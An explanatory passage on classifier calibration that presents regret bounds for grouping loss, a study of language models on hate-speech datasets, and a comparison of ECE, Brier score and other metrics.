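Besides working out when grouping loss must cause wrong decisions, *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* puts limits on the resulting regret, which is the extra cost compared with decisions based on the true probabilities. Within a group of inputs with the same prediction, let C be their average true probability, GL the variance of their true probabilities, t the threshold and U the sum of the costs of the two kinds of error. After recalibration,

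$$U\,\bigl[\mathrm{GL} - V_{\min}\bigr]_+ \;\le\; \text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{U}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{GL} + (C-t)^2} - |C-t|\right)$$

where the brackets turn negative values into zero and $V_{\min}$ is the largest variance that need not cause any mistakes. It equals (1 − C)(C − t) if C is above the threshold and C(t − C) if it is below.

In the earlier group of cancer patients, half have a true risk of 1 and half have a true risk of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5 and a loss of 1 for either error, the formula puts the regret between 0.24 and 0.31 per patient, and the actual regret is 0.30. If the doctor treated everyone with a risk above 0.1, the regret would be zero, because both halves would be treated even if the doctor knew their true risks. A constant prediction of 0.5 for coin tosses has a regret of 0.40 in world B, which is the formula's upper limit, and zero in world A.

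The researchers tested six language models on 14 hate-speech datasets with 11 thresholds. They used the formulas to predict how much fine-tuning would improve each model's decisions. The predictions explained 83% of the variation in this benefit, while calibration errors, the Brier score and AUROC each explained at most 20%. The predictions also explained about 50% of the variation in the part of the benefit that recalibration could not provide, compared with at most 10% for each of the other measures.

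The comparison favours the regret formulas because they use the decision threshold and the other measures do not. The benefit depends heavily on that threshold, so no measure that omits it could have done well across all 11. Even so, regret is the only measure in this section whose estimate can differ between the two worlds of coins when the predictions are the same. It estimates grouping loss by splitting the inputs into regions, as described earlier, so it too can miss differences between inputs.

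### The coins and the noisy pictures

The other measures use only a model's outputs and one outcome per input or run, so none of them can distinguish world A from world B. The table shows this for a model that always predicts 0.5. It also covers models A and B from the discussion of corrupted inputs, where noise cut the accuracy of both from 0.9 to 0.6 but only B's confidence fell with it.

| Measure | Fair coins | Biased coins | Clean pictures, either model | Noisy pictures, model A | Noisy pictures, model B |
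|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score of the confidence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| ECUAS, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| CSR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

(ECUAS has a different scale for two classes than for many, so its values for coins and pictures are not comparable.)

On clean pictures, every measure gives the two models the same value. A proper score predicts the effect of noise no better than ECE does, and Martin-Maroto and colleagues warn that their risk estimate can mislead once the inputs change. Regret can mislead too, because the frequencies and the grouping loss may both differ on noisy inputs.

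With labelled noisy pictures, all four measures score model B better or at least show a problem with model A. The Brier score and ECUAS also show that noise made model B less useful, which ECE and CSR do not. But a rise in the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.24 could mean that the pictures have become unreadable or that model B cannot read pictures that are still readable. Only a better score from another model on the same noisy pictures would show that the problem lay with model B.

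### Why some researchers keep ECE

A proper score combines several properties, so a good score need not mean good calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a complex model can get a low loss because it is accurate, and that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. In the worked example, calibration error makes up only 0.004 of the Brier score of 0.127, so perfect recalibration would improve the score by only about 3%, even though the model is overconfident by 25 percentage points on 50 of its predictions. Another model that was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones could have a lower Brier score despite much worse calibration.

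Chidambaram and Ge therefore keep ECE but want it always reported with a proper score, which would have exposed their constant-confidence trick. They would also prefer a calibration measure derived from the same proper score, so that the two numbers are consistent. *RCProb* likewise recommends reporting both a calibration measure and a proper score.

Ferrer and Ramos accept part of this. They propose calibration loss, the amount by which recalibration lowers a proper score, to help developers decide whether recalibration is worthwhile. They see no use for calibration measures once nobody can change the system. That is reasonable when choosing between two finished models with known costs, but people also have to interpret the probabilities of the model they have. A doctor who knows that the event has occurred about 30% of the time when this classifier gave 0.55 can allow for the difference.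 That information comes from the individual bins used to compute ECE, not from ECE itself or the Brier score.
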